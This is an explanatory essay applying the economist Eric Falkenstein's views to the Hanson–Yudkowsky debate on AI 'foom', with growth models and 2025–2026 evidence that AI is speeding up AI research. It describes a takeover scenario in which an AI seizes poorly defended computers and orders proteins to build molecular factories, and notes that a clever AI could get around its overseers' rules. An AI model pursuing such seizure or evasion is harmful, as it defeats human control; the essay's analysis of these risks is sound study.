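# Eric Falkenstein's criticism of AI foom and rapid-takeoff arguments

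## The claim of a sudden AI takeoff and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Eric Falkenstein is a finance economist and the author of Falkenblog, a blog on investing and economics that he wrote most actively around 2010. Its *About Me* page lists his 1994 doctorate from Northwestern University on the low returns of highly volatile shares, a model he built for Moody's to estimate private companies' default risk, and later jobs at hedge funds. He also describes himself as a longtime libertarian. From June to December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky used their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, to debate whether an artificial intelligence might improve itself so fast that it could take over the world before anyone had time to respond. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked on the risks of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence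 Research Institute in 2013. Economists could also read Hanson's thoughts on the subject on the economics site Econlib (2008), which shared them that June. Falkenstein's relevant remarks, from 2009 and 2010, concern intelligence, innovation and central planning, so any view of AI drawn from them is an inference.

The claim is called "foom", after the sound of something shooting upward. It means a sudden, very fast rise in one AI's abilities, driven by recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI improves its own design and uses the gain to make further improvements. Writers on the subject call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI a takeoff, which is fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A takeoff is local if one project or machine outgrows the rest of the world, rather than the whole economy sharing the gains. The word "foom" is still in use,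 and Der Spiegel (2026) used it in an article on recursive self-improvement.

### From Good's premise to foom

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, supplied the premise in 1965, in a paragraph that Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, and could build one better than itself. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In that paragraph, he did not specify how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build. Yudkowsky notes that the philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise, which is that a given increase in a system's intelligence must yield an equal increase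 in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

In *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), Yudkowsky adds a distinction between a process of design and its products. Natural selection made cats, which are far more complex than natural selection, but cats do not redesign natural selection. Similarly, people have accumulated discoveries for centuries with brains that have the same main parts as those of the first farmers. He calls the part that stays fixed a protected level. Occasionally a product has changed the process a little, as sex did in evolution and science did in human thought, and he thinks a faster epoch began each time. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no protected level in the part that thinks, so he refuses to extend old growth curves past its arrival.

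Yudkowsky made the same point using bonds in *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post. If an investor spends the interest on a bond, total receipts rise in a straight line, but if the investor buys more bonds with it, they compound. When a whole chain of processes feeds back into itself this way, Yudkowsky expects that either each improvement will yield too little further improvement and the process will die away, or it will go foom. He argues that steady growth at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compares to flying through a keyhole.

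*Hard Takeoff* also gives several reasons to expect jumps in an AI's progress. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to carry out its planned changes. It might get ten thousand times the hardware by breaking into poorly defended computers on the internet or renting a great many. Yudkowsky guesses that the speedup could be as little as tenfold, but each later improvement would then run on the larger base. Processors of the time also ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a good enough program might think much faster than a person on existing machines. The sharpest jump, in his view, would come when the AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on it.

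The takeoff is local because it is fast. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, describes the scenario as lasting perhaps weeks or even hours, and a rival some months behind would have no time to copy the leader. Yudkowsky sketches how such a lead might turn into power over the physical world. The AI first rewrites its software and acquires more hardware, neither of which requires a new chip factory. It then learns to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the products to build its own molecular factories. Each step is a further assumption, and Yudkowsky warns that any concrete scenario includes many of them.

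### The dispute in one equation

A small equation helps to locate the disagreement. It is an illustration only; neither man proposed it. Let *I* stand for an AI's ability and suppose that it grows as

dI/dt = kI^p

The exponent *p* measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. The constant *k* covers everything else that sets the pace, such as hardware, money and the time experiments take. In this example, *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year.

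| Exponent p | I after 10 years | I after 15 years | I after 19 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | Growth goes on, at a falling percentage rate |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | Ability doubles every 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | Ability becomes infinite at year 20 |

For the first ten years the three cases look much alike. For any *p* other than 1, the solution is I = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p)), and if *p* is greater than 1, this becomes infinite at t = 1/((p − 1)k). No real machine has infinite ability, and Yudkowsky does not think one would, so some physical limit must have taken over by that time. The disagreement is therefore largely about the value of *p*.

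The debate concerns what Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He describes three cases by analogy with neutrons in a uranium pile. In the "fizzle", each equal step in performance needs several times more computing than the last, and self-improvement soon stalls. In the "combustion", AI joins a world economy that already compounds, and the growth rate climbs gradually, with no single machine contributing much of the total. He attributes this view roughly to Hanson, while admitting that Hanson had not confirmed it. For the third case, the explosion, he relies on human evolution, which seems to have produced large gains in ability without needing ten times as long for each new step. This evidence is thin because it concerns blind selection working on primate brains, and in *Optimization and the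 Singularity* he called his reasoning from Earth's history "mere analogic reasoning".

The value of *k* also matters, and it need not stay constant. If it halves every ten years, as it might if experiments grew slower and more expensive, the case with *p* = 1.5 never explodes, and ability levels off just below 13. If *k* instead jumps from 0.1 to 10 while *p* stays at 1, growth is ordinary compound growth, but ability doubles every 25 days. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* similarly objected that the rate in Yudkowsky's bond equation can take any value, so no keyhole separates slow from fast. Yudkowsky answered a similar challenge in the same thread by saying that people live at one narrow range of speeds, and that most possible rates would look to them like a standstill or an explosion. He compared this to judging how small a target is without plotting a path to it. The distinction is fair,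 but it helps only if one knows something about which rates are likely, and he had already conceded that no mathematics would predict the course of a takeoff.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson expects drastic change too. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), he divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. For the hunting era he uses population, which rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over some 2 million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth became some 250 times faster with the change to farming and then some 60 times faster with the change to industry. Each change took much less time than one doubling had taken before it.

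Hanson writes that a third jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. That is somewhat shorter than his own factors imply, since fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is about three months. He counts nine doublings in the hunting era, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so another change seems due if the eras are alike. He is tentative about all of this. When the article came out, he wrote on his blog that its opening was too bold and that his last draft had said only that such a break "may" come.

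Hanson thinks the likely cause is a machine that can replace human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and an innovation confined to a small sector cannot change the total much. He proposes whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth perhaps thousands. An economy that could manufacture trained workers instead of raising them from birth would grow far faster, even if none of them were cleverer than the person copied. In the equation, this is a large rise in *k* across the whole economy, with *p* still near 1. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore both see the world transformed within a few years and still disagree about who would own the result.

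### Could one project keep its gains to itself?

Hanson bases his doubts about a local takeoff on how things usually improve. In the same article he observes that better parts bring ever smaller gains to the whole. Computers doubled their power for the price every couple of years, for example, but people typing documents hardly noticed. He argues that most useful gains are small and come from the people who build and use a thing, so more use brings more improvement, which favours a large trading economy over a closed laboratory.

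Hanson turns this into a challenge in the opening posts of the debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He describes an imaginary firm called UberTool that is seeking investment. It has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep the improved versions secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His example of someone who came close to trying it is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that even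 a visit to the future would not have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that human brains differed from Engelbart's tools in how quickly output became input to the next round. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing overall but was unsure that he had fully met this challenge. Writing, Häggström suggests, might take 2 per cent of a researcher's time, so improving the word processor soon stops mattering. The thinking inside an AI might make up 90 per cent of the work, but the same limit applies, because if the remaining 10 per cent never gets faster, even instantaneous thought speeds up research only tenfold. The AI could go further only by speeding up the other tasks as well, which raises the question of why the same argument fails for word processors. A tenfold speedup is still large, and might be enough to leave competitors behind.

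Hanson's other reason is that information leaks. He lists several factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead, including what rivals can learn about its work, shared standards, and firms' need for one another's products, which passes part of any winner's gain to its suppliers. He thinks farming and industry spread their benefits more widely than earlier transitions mainly because information had become harder to contain. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other factors, including whether a resource can be shared. Many people can use the same good design, but an AI that seizes the internet's poorly defended computers can keep other AIs out of them.

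In a later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argued from base rates. Thousands of factors affect growth, so millions of feedback loops are possible. For example, denser cities produce more innovation, which makes it possible to build denser cities. Yet there have been at most about five large jumps in growth. The fact that we can imagine another loop, in which intelligence increases intelligence, is therefore weak evidence that it will cause the next jump.

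### The quarrel over analogies

Yudkowsky's main reply is that such arguments depend on which past cases one picks. He calls this "reference class tennis" in a passage Hanson quotes in *Foom Debate, Again*. Hanson picks the farming and industrial revolutions and predicts a competitive economy full of AIs, the inventor Ray Kurzweil picks exponentially improving technologies and predicts steady progress, and somebody else picks evolution and predicts a struggle for survival. Yudkowsky would rather ask how a particular machine would work. He also thinks Hanson plots the wrong quantity. If the next great invention were a series of pills that each added five IQ points, he writes in *Optimization and the Singularity*, the economy might double every seven years or so. Forecasting a one-month doubling time for both the pills and a self-improving AI would, in his view, ignore how each one works.

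Hanson replies that he never claimed to have the one true analogy. He treats past jumps as a weak starting estimate that such events are rare and that their gains have been spreading more equally. He argues that anyone who thinks an AI's ability to redesign itself will break this pattern has to say which category of cause that ability belongs to. He wants the category to come from the economics of growth, where researchers have tested their concepts on real cases, rather than be invented for the purpose.

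Neither side has much data. Häggström, a statistician, thinks Hanson's handful of transitions is too few to extrapolate from, especially without a mechanism that would make the pattern continue. Yudkowsky offers a mechanism, self-improvement, but nobody had observed it in 2008. Hanson's weak estimate should probably carry some weight until somebody measures the returns on self-improvement directly, and little weight after that.

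### The 2011 debate

The two debated in person in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. According to Hanson's account, *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the motion was that whoever moved first in an intelligence explosion would soon control "a much larger fraction of their new world" than the pioneers of farming and industry controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

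Hanson thought the likelihood of a sudden takeoff depended on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the design of thinking in general are. If there are many big ones, a team that finds the first could build an AI that finds the second before anyone else does, and so on until the AI learns faster than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky gave three reasons to believe in big insights: people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, human reasoning has many known faults, and humans came to dominate chimpanzees completely. Hanson explained each differently. He argued that mental abilities can be correlated even if clever and less clever brains have the same design, and that some errors may result from thinking quickly and with little effort. He also argued that humans pulled away from chimpanzees because culture brings little benefit until it passes a threshold,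 after which knowledge accumulates.

To support his view, Hanson cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps, and the experience of older AI researchers, who tend to see new designs as old ones rearranged. He also cited Doug Lenat, whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky admired for its design. Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that the real obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common sense. The example partly undercuts Hanson's case, because he admits that Cyc still did not learn fast.

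Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards, Hanson led by 33 to 32. He put his "win" in quotation marks and said it probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually gain in such debates. The result is also hard to interpret because the total fell from 85 votes to 65, with Yudkowsky losing 13 and Hanson 7. In the LessWrong discussion *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one participant reported that, according to the recording, the total fell because more listeners were undecided.

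### Two other economists

Arnold Kling, who blogged at Econlib, doubted in October 2009 that AI would get far enough for the question to arise. He called optimism about AI a variation on the "fatal conceit", Friedrich Hayek's phrase for the belief that planners can design an order that depends on knowledge no planner has. Kling argued that most human intelligence is tacit knowledge built up from sensory experience, whereas AI researchers were trying to design intelligence from the top down. Hanson replied in the comments the next day that a brain emulation would inherit all of a person's tacit knowledge directly. In a later Econlib post (2009), Kling wrote that nobody could ever falsify the claim that engineers will "someday" reverse-engineer the brain, and that if they set milestones he would probably bet against them.

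Hanson's reply answers the point about tacit knowledge, but it supports his own scenario more than Yudkowsky's. Engineers might copy a brain without understanding it, and a copy that no one understands, including the copy itself, would be hard to redesign rapidly. Another commenter gave Kling the more general answer that a computer can also learn from experience and pass what it learns to the next computer without loss. Kling's argument applies best to systems like Cyc, whose knowledge people enter by hand.

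Bryan Caplan, another economist, wrote about the debate on Econlib in September 2013, when it appeared as a book. He agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. Caplan wrote that smarter creatures show no clear tendency to make themselves smarter. Adults with high IQs do not gain more intelligence over time, and neither do those who spend their careers studying intelligence. He added that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

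Several readers answered that clever people cannot rewire their own brains, while a program may be able to edit its own code. In terms of the equation, Caplan had observed creatures for which *k* is close to zero, so his observations are almost no evidence about *p*. His second point is harder to dismiss, since every real growth process does reach a limit. But we can know that growth will level off without knowing where, and a limit far above human ability would still allow everything Yudkowsky feared.

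## Falkenstein's objections and how they compare

The objections in this section come from Falkenstein's writing on careers, politics, batteries and economic theory, and applying them to foom is an inference. Another blog reposted most of the passages at length on an archive page that opens with Isegoria's *Gary Gorton vs. Michael Lewis* (2010).

Hanson knew Falkenstein's work, at least in finance. In August 2009 he described a new book in which Falkenstein argued that riskier investments do not earn more on average, because investors care about how they do relative to other people. Hanson's best guess was that Falkenstein was "basically right" (quoted in Econlib, 2009), but he added that Falkenstein would probably get little credit even if events proved him right.

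### Returns to intelligence

Three months later Falkenstein wrote that innovators generally get little reward, and he thought they mostly deserve little. He argued that very clever people have more unconventional ideas, most of which are wrong. This doesn't show in school because teachers supply the questions. Once people have to find their own, the cleverest tend to choose paths that are "usually irrelevant or wrong". He reckoned that for every successful model like Black-Derman-Toy, which is used to price interest-rate options, there were hundreds of convoluted in-house models of no value. He put the best IQ for the leader of a large group at about 125, and suspected that people with MBAs would rule less disastrously than people with PhDs because they are less sure of themselves. He opened an October 2010 post about the finance professor John Campbell (Falkenblog 2010) with the saying that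 some things are so silly that only the highly educated can believe them.

If machines were like this, each gain in an AI's intelligence would bring a larger share of bad ideas, and self-improvement would slow down. In the growth equation, *p* would fall as *I* rose. But Falkenstein was writing about what innovation does for the innovator. Someone who spends ten years on a wrong idea loses a good part of a career, far more than a program loses if it can test an idea in an hour. Suppose one idea in 300 works. At an hour per test, an AI would need about twelve days to try all 300. If each test took a month and the AI could run only one at a time, it would need 25 years. The objection therefore has force mainly where testing is slow or expensive.

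The figure of 125 transfers less well, because Falkenstein gave a partly political reason for it. In an August 2009 post, which appears in Isegoria's *Strategy a Function of Skill* (2009), he wrote that people do not want highly intelligent rulers because they would be harder to control. He drew on an anthropological theory that weaker men in early human groups combined against anyone who tried to dominate them, sometimes mocking him and sometimes killing him. A limit that followers impose on leaders is not evidence that clever people think badly, but it does suggest another obstacle to an AI takeover, that people would join forces against the machine. They would need to notice in time, though, and they might not if the takeoff lasted only weeks.

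Falkenstein also thought that a big enough gap in intelligence would be decisive. Reviewing the film *Avatar* on Falkenblog (2009), he wrote that when species from different ecosystems meet, one usually has a hundred times the brainpower of the other. He would bet on the species that had crossed light years to get there, and he did not expect it to serve mankind "in a way we would like". He was joking, but the remark is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more intelligence eventually stops helping. Yudkowsky makes much the same argument about intelligence gaps by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

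Hanson shares some of Falkenstein's doubts about how much raw intelligence can achieve, since he credits culture for most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees. His forecast does not require machines smarter than people.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that the talents Falkenstein found missing in very clever people are also products of the brain. In *Why care about artificial intelligence?*, Kaj Sotala quotes him listing enthusiasm, social skills and rationality among the cognitive abilities beyond "book smarts" that help people succeed. Judging which ideas deserve ten years of work is another such ability, so an AI that surpassed people at everything would by definition be better at it, but this doesn't explain how the AI would acquire good judgement. Falkenstein thought that members of Mensa, the high-IQ society, and researchers with PhDs had about the same IQ, but that the researchers were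 more disciplined and less creative. If such traits vary separately in people, developers could also build a machine that was brilliant at generating ideas and poor at choosing among them.

### Limits of central direction

In October 2009 the Obama administration announced $3.4 billion in grants for advanced electricity-grid projects. Falkenstein called this an "alpha delusion", using investors' term for returns that come from skill. He argued that extreme intelligence and a command of detail help someone develop a technology but do not "scale at the managerial level", because a ruler cannot supervise everything and people find endless ways around rules from the top. In his view, the most a leader can usefully do is enforce the rules and get out of the way. He thought people who are smart but not too smart have the advantage of knowing that they do not know more than everyone else. He cited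 Hayek's observation that people undervalue the market because nobody designed it.

He also used Hayek's phrase "fatal conceit", which Kling applied that same month to engineers trying to design a mind. Falkenstein's version would apply to the AI itself when it tried to run things. One of his August posts, on American housing policy, adds a reason faster thinking might not help much. He complained that researchers had taken forty years to document the effects of one programme, so nobody would be able to judge a large new policy within his lifetime. An AI in charge of a country could draft a policy in a second but would still have to wait to see how people responded.

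All of this applies much more to takeover than to self-improvement. An AI that edits its own code is instructing a program that has no interests of its own to protect. A very large AI made up of many copies might still have trouble combining what each copy had learned, but copies with the same goals would have less reason to cheat one another than citizens do.

This argument helps Hanson most, because the rapid growth he forecasts comes from a market of competing emulations with no central planner. A follower of Hayek could therefore accept Hanson's account of takeoff while rejecting Yudkowsky's.

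Yudkowsky can answer that his AI would replace the economy and so never has to manage it. Once the AI has built its molecular factories, it needs nobody's cooperation. This is a good answer if the factories are possible, but until they exist, the AI depends on laboratories, electricity companies and chip makers, any of which might refuse to serve it.

Falkenstein's point about rules can also be used against his argument. If ordinary people can get around rules written by clever officials, an AI cleverer than its overseers could probably get around their rules too. The advice to enforce the rules and get out of the way is sound only if the overseers can enforce them.

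### Batteries and the supply of ideas

In the same post, Falkenstein used the example of batteries. He wrote that Obama's officials behaved as though batteries would hold "ten times the power" if only somebody tried to develop them. But people had been trying for a long time, since the electric car is older than the internal combustion engine, and the reward was obvious to anyone whose laptop or phone kept running out. He suggested that if investors still held back, perhaps the informed expected return was low. The same could be said of AI, since a huge reward for building a machine that improves itself does not make it easy to build.

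Whether the example counts against foom depends on why progress was slow. Chemistry may permit few batteries that are much better, in which case cleverer researchers would find little. Or there may be many good designs that human researchers are too few or too slow to find, in which case an AI could help enormously. We would expect a long wait either way. Testing also takes time, however clever the designer. A battery that has to survive 1,000 charges, at two a day, needs 500 days of testing unless someone finds a shortcut. Batteries have also become much cheaper since 2009 without any single magic solution, so the example is weaker than it was when Falkenstein chose it.

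Yudkowsky would object that unchanged human brains did all this research. The record shows what happens when more people of the usual kind work on a problem, which may be a poor guide to what better minds would do. A better battery also does not design the next battery. Hanson partly answers this last point with the example of Engelbart, whose computer tools helped make better tools but did not lead to a takeoff.

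Hanson agrees with Falkenstein that most innovations are small, but his forecast differs. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary of his position, which attributes the steady growth of the industrial era to innovations being "typically tiny compared to the world economy". He still expects another jump in growth sometime in the next few centuries if past trends continue, while Falkenstein's post makes no exception for rare jumps.

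In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent disputes about the future of AI are best understood as subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than objective disagreements about the technologies. For example, someone who compares AI to batteries will expect slow progress, while someone who compares it to computer chips will expect fast progress. But part of the dispute over rapid takeoff is factual, because researchers can measure how long experiments take and how much sooner a better researcher finds something that works.

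### What would count against foom?

In March 2010 Falkenstein responded to an interview in which the economist Edmund Phelps said that macroeconomics had been very productive over the past generation. Falkenstein thought its new methods had mostly let people show rigorously that some things could be true. "Theories that explain everything explain nothing," he wrote. Respected economists still could not agree whether an extra dollar of government spending added more or less than a dollar to the economy.

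In December 2009, Falkenstein wrote on Falkenblog that a good theory lets people predict or simplify better than they could without it, and that much good theory, including Hayek's and Adam Smith's, is best put in plain words. He also repeated a story from the economist David Hakes about a paper that journals had rejected as self-evident. Hakes's co-author rewrote it with fifteen equations and a mathematical appendix, until Hakes could no longer understand it, and the next journal accepted it. So Falkenstein could hardly have faulted Yudkowsky for arguing in prose rather than equations.

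Falkenstein disliked models flexible enough to fit any result. He wrote that he could have built one for his own theory of risk, with a parameter running from 0 to 1 that had the standard theory at one end and his at the other, but he thought that would be "disingenuous, pretentious, and ambiguous". The growth equation has the same fault if nobody commits to a value of the exponent *p* in advance, because someone who chooses it after seeing the result hasn't predicted that result.

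Yudkowsky did make a more definite claim. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* quotes a "strong claim", advocated by Good and Yudkowsky, that each improvement in intelligence will trigger on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others, the expected chain is ten improvements long, including the first. At 0.99 it is a hundred long, and above 1 it has no end until something outside it intervenes. Yudkowsky would therefore be wrong if AI systems did nearly all the work of improving AI for many years and progress stayed steady at a pace people could follow.

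Foom is hard to falsify before that point. Slow progress today is consistent with it, because a believer can always say that AI has not reached the threshold. Falkenstein had already objected to this kind of reasoning in finance. He complained on Falkenblog (2013) that academics will declare whatever asset does best over the next twenty years to have been risky, which made their theory "clearly nonfalsifiable". A believer in foom can avoid the charge by saying beforehand what level of ability counts as the threshold and how long afterwards the explosion should come.

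Other critics made this complaint about AI directly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute's arguments were "too vague" to allow a tight rebuttal. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the danger, so he had to construct one himself. Caplan's version, on Econlib, was that people learn more about the world from observation than from imagination. Hanson's demand that Yudkowsky use concepts economists have already tested is a milder form of the same objection. But foom would happen only once, if at all, and a rule that people may believe only what they have already observed would rule out every forecast of a first event, including Hanson's.

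Falkenstein's advice on forecasting, from August 2009, is probably more useful here. He described an experiment by Tversky and Edwards in which 70 per cent of the cards were blue and 30 per cent red, in random order. People guessing the next card said blue about 70 per cent of the time, which makes them right 58 per cent of the time. Someone who always says blue is right 70 per cent of the time. Falkenstein concluded that good forecasts look too simple, and that each added detail makes a scenario more convincing, "like a good novel", but less likely.

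Yudkowsky's route from stolen computing power to molecular factories is a scenario of this kind. If it had five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole scenario would have a 33 per cent chance. He can reply that the route is only an example and that the AI needs just one that works. That helps with the details of the takeover, but every route still requires the AI to improve itself rapidly and keep its lead.

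The card game also leaves out the stakes. Always saying blue is the best policy when every mistake is equally bad. Somebody who predicts "no takeoff this year" every year will be right nearly every time, but if Yudkowsky is correct, the one mistake could mean losing everything. In an interview on this issue, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that with most problems, one should expect to wait until they appear in some substantial form before trying to deal with them. He allowed that there could be exceptions, and said the dispute over AI is mostly about arguments that AI is one.

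## How the objections stand against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

In 2008 nobody had seen an AI improve AI. By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the research at the companies that build them, so we can check three claims a foom sceptic would make: that self-improvement runs into diminishing returns, that slow steps elsewhere absorb the gains, and that rivals keep up. Falkenstein did not make these claims about AI, so the results do not show whether he was right.

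### Does AI speed up its own development?

The most direct measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other labs' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

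Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR does scrutinize such claims. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

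The acceleration is also recent. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) found that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. There had still been no very large jumps.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their methods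 give dates for this from February 2027 to mid-2028. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change, so an error in that report would affect much of the forecast.

A doubled pace does not show that progress will keep accelerating. That would depend on what economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software. Each improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. Roughly, *r* is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the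 total research effort behind it doubles. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps a steady pace if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

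These numbers also give a rough value for *p*, the exponent in the growth equation. If ability equals total research effort raised to the power *r*, and effort accumulates in proportion to ability, then *p* = 2 − 1/*r*. The estimates put *p* between about 1.17 and 1.47, and any value above 1 implies explosive growth. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about, but it rests on limited data from years when people did the research.

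It also leaves out chips. AI researchers still have to run experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares two models of how far extra thinking can replace extra computing. In the baseline model the two are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, so the two hardly substitute for each other, and a lab with ten times the researchers and the same chips gets little more done. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but think nobody has the data to settle the matter. Training runs also add delay, since each can take three months or more. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026)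 points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

### Do bottlenecks absorb the gains?

Bottlenecks absorb much of the gain in research labour, even at Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working to produce the doubling in AI progress that METR reports. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the study. Growth in computing supplies part of all AI progress, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Improving software takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, output rises only with the square root of labour, so this speedup requires four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which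 brings Cotra's estimate to around ten times. On these figures, a tenfold gain in labour produces a twofold gain in progress, which is still large.

At ordinary software firms, less of the gain in coding reaches released software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied AI coding tools from simple autocompletion to agents that work unsupervised. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent, but developers started only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. It also reports that more apps reached the popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The study covers 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026, according to Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The study estimates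 the elasticity of substitution between AI's coding and the human work that follows at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

If coding and the later human work, such as review and distribution, count equally towards finished software, and the elasticity is 0.25, a 180 per cent rise in coding alone raises output by 24 per cent. Even an infinite rise would raise it by only 26 per cent. But if AI made the later work 180 per cent more productive too, output would rise by 180 per cent, so the limit lasts only as long as people have to do the later work.

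Researchers have studied code review more closely than any other step. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code needed revision, as a sceptic would predict.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes), they compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also used colleagues whose AI use did not change as a comparison group. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer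 first used AI and kept rising with experience. The company reached its target only in the tenth month, and output barely rose in its oldest code.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The company responded by giving much of the checking to automated reviewers, while its human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. It overcame the bottleneck within a year, and developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, though the reversal rate would miss problems that nobody had noticed.

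AI research shows a similar shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in the open-source projects it covers, the median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For the most heavily automated contributors, that share fell from about half in 2024 to below 30 per cent. Less review removes a delay, but it also means fewer people understand what the AI has changed.

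Studies of ordinary software firms are a weak test of foom, because an AI could improve itself inside a laboratory for some time before most firms changed how they worked. Chan and colleagues cite a report from one AI laboratory, Anthropic, that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, while people were more closely involved in the rest.

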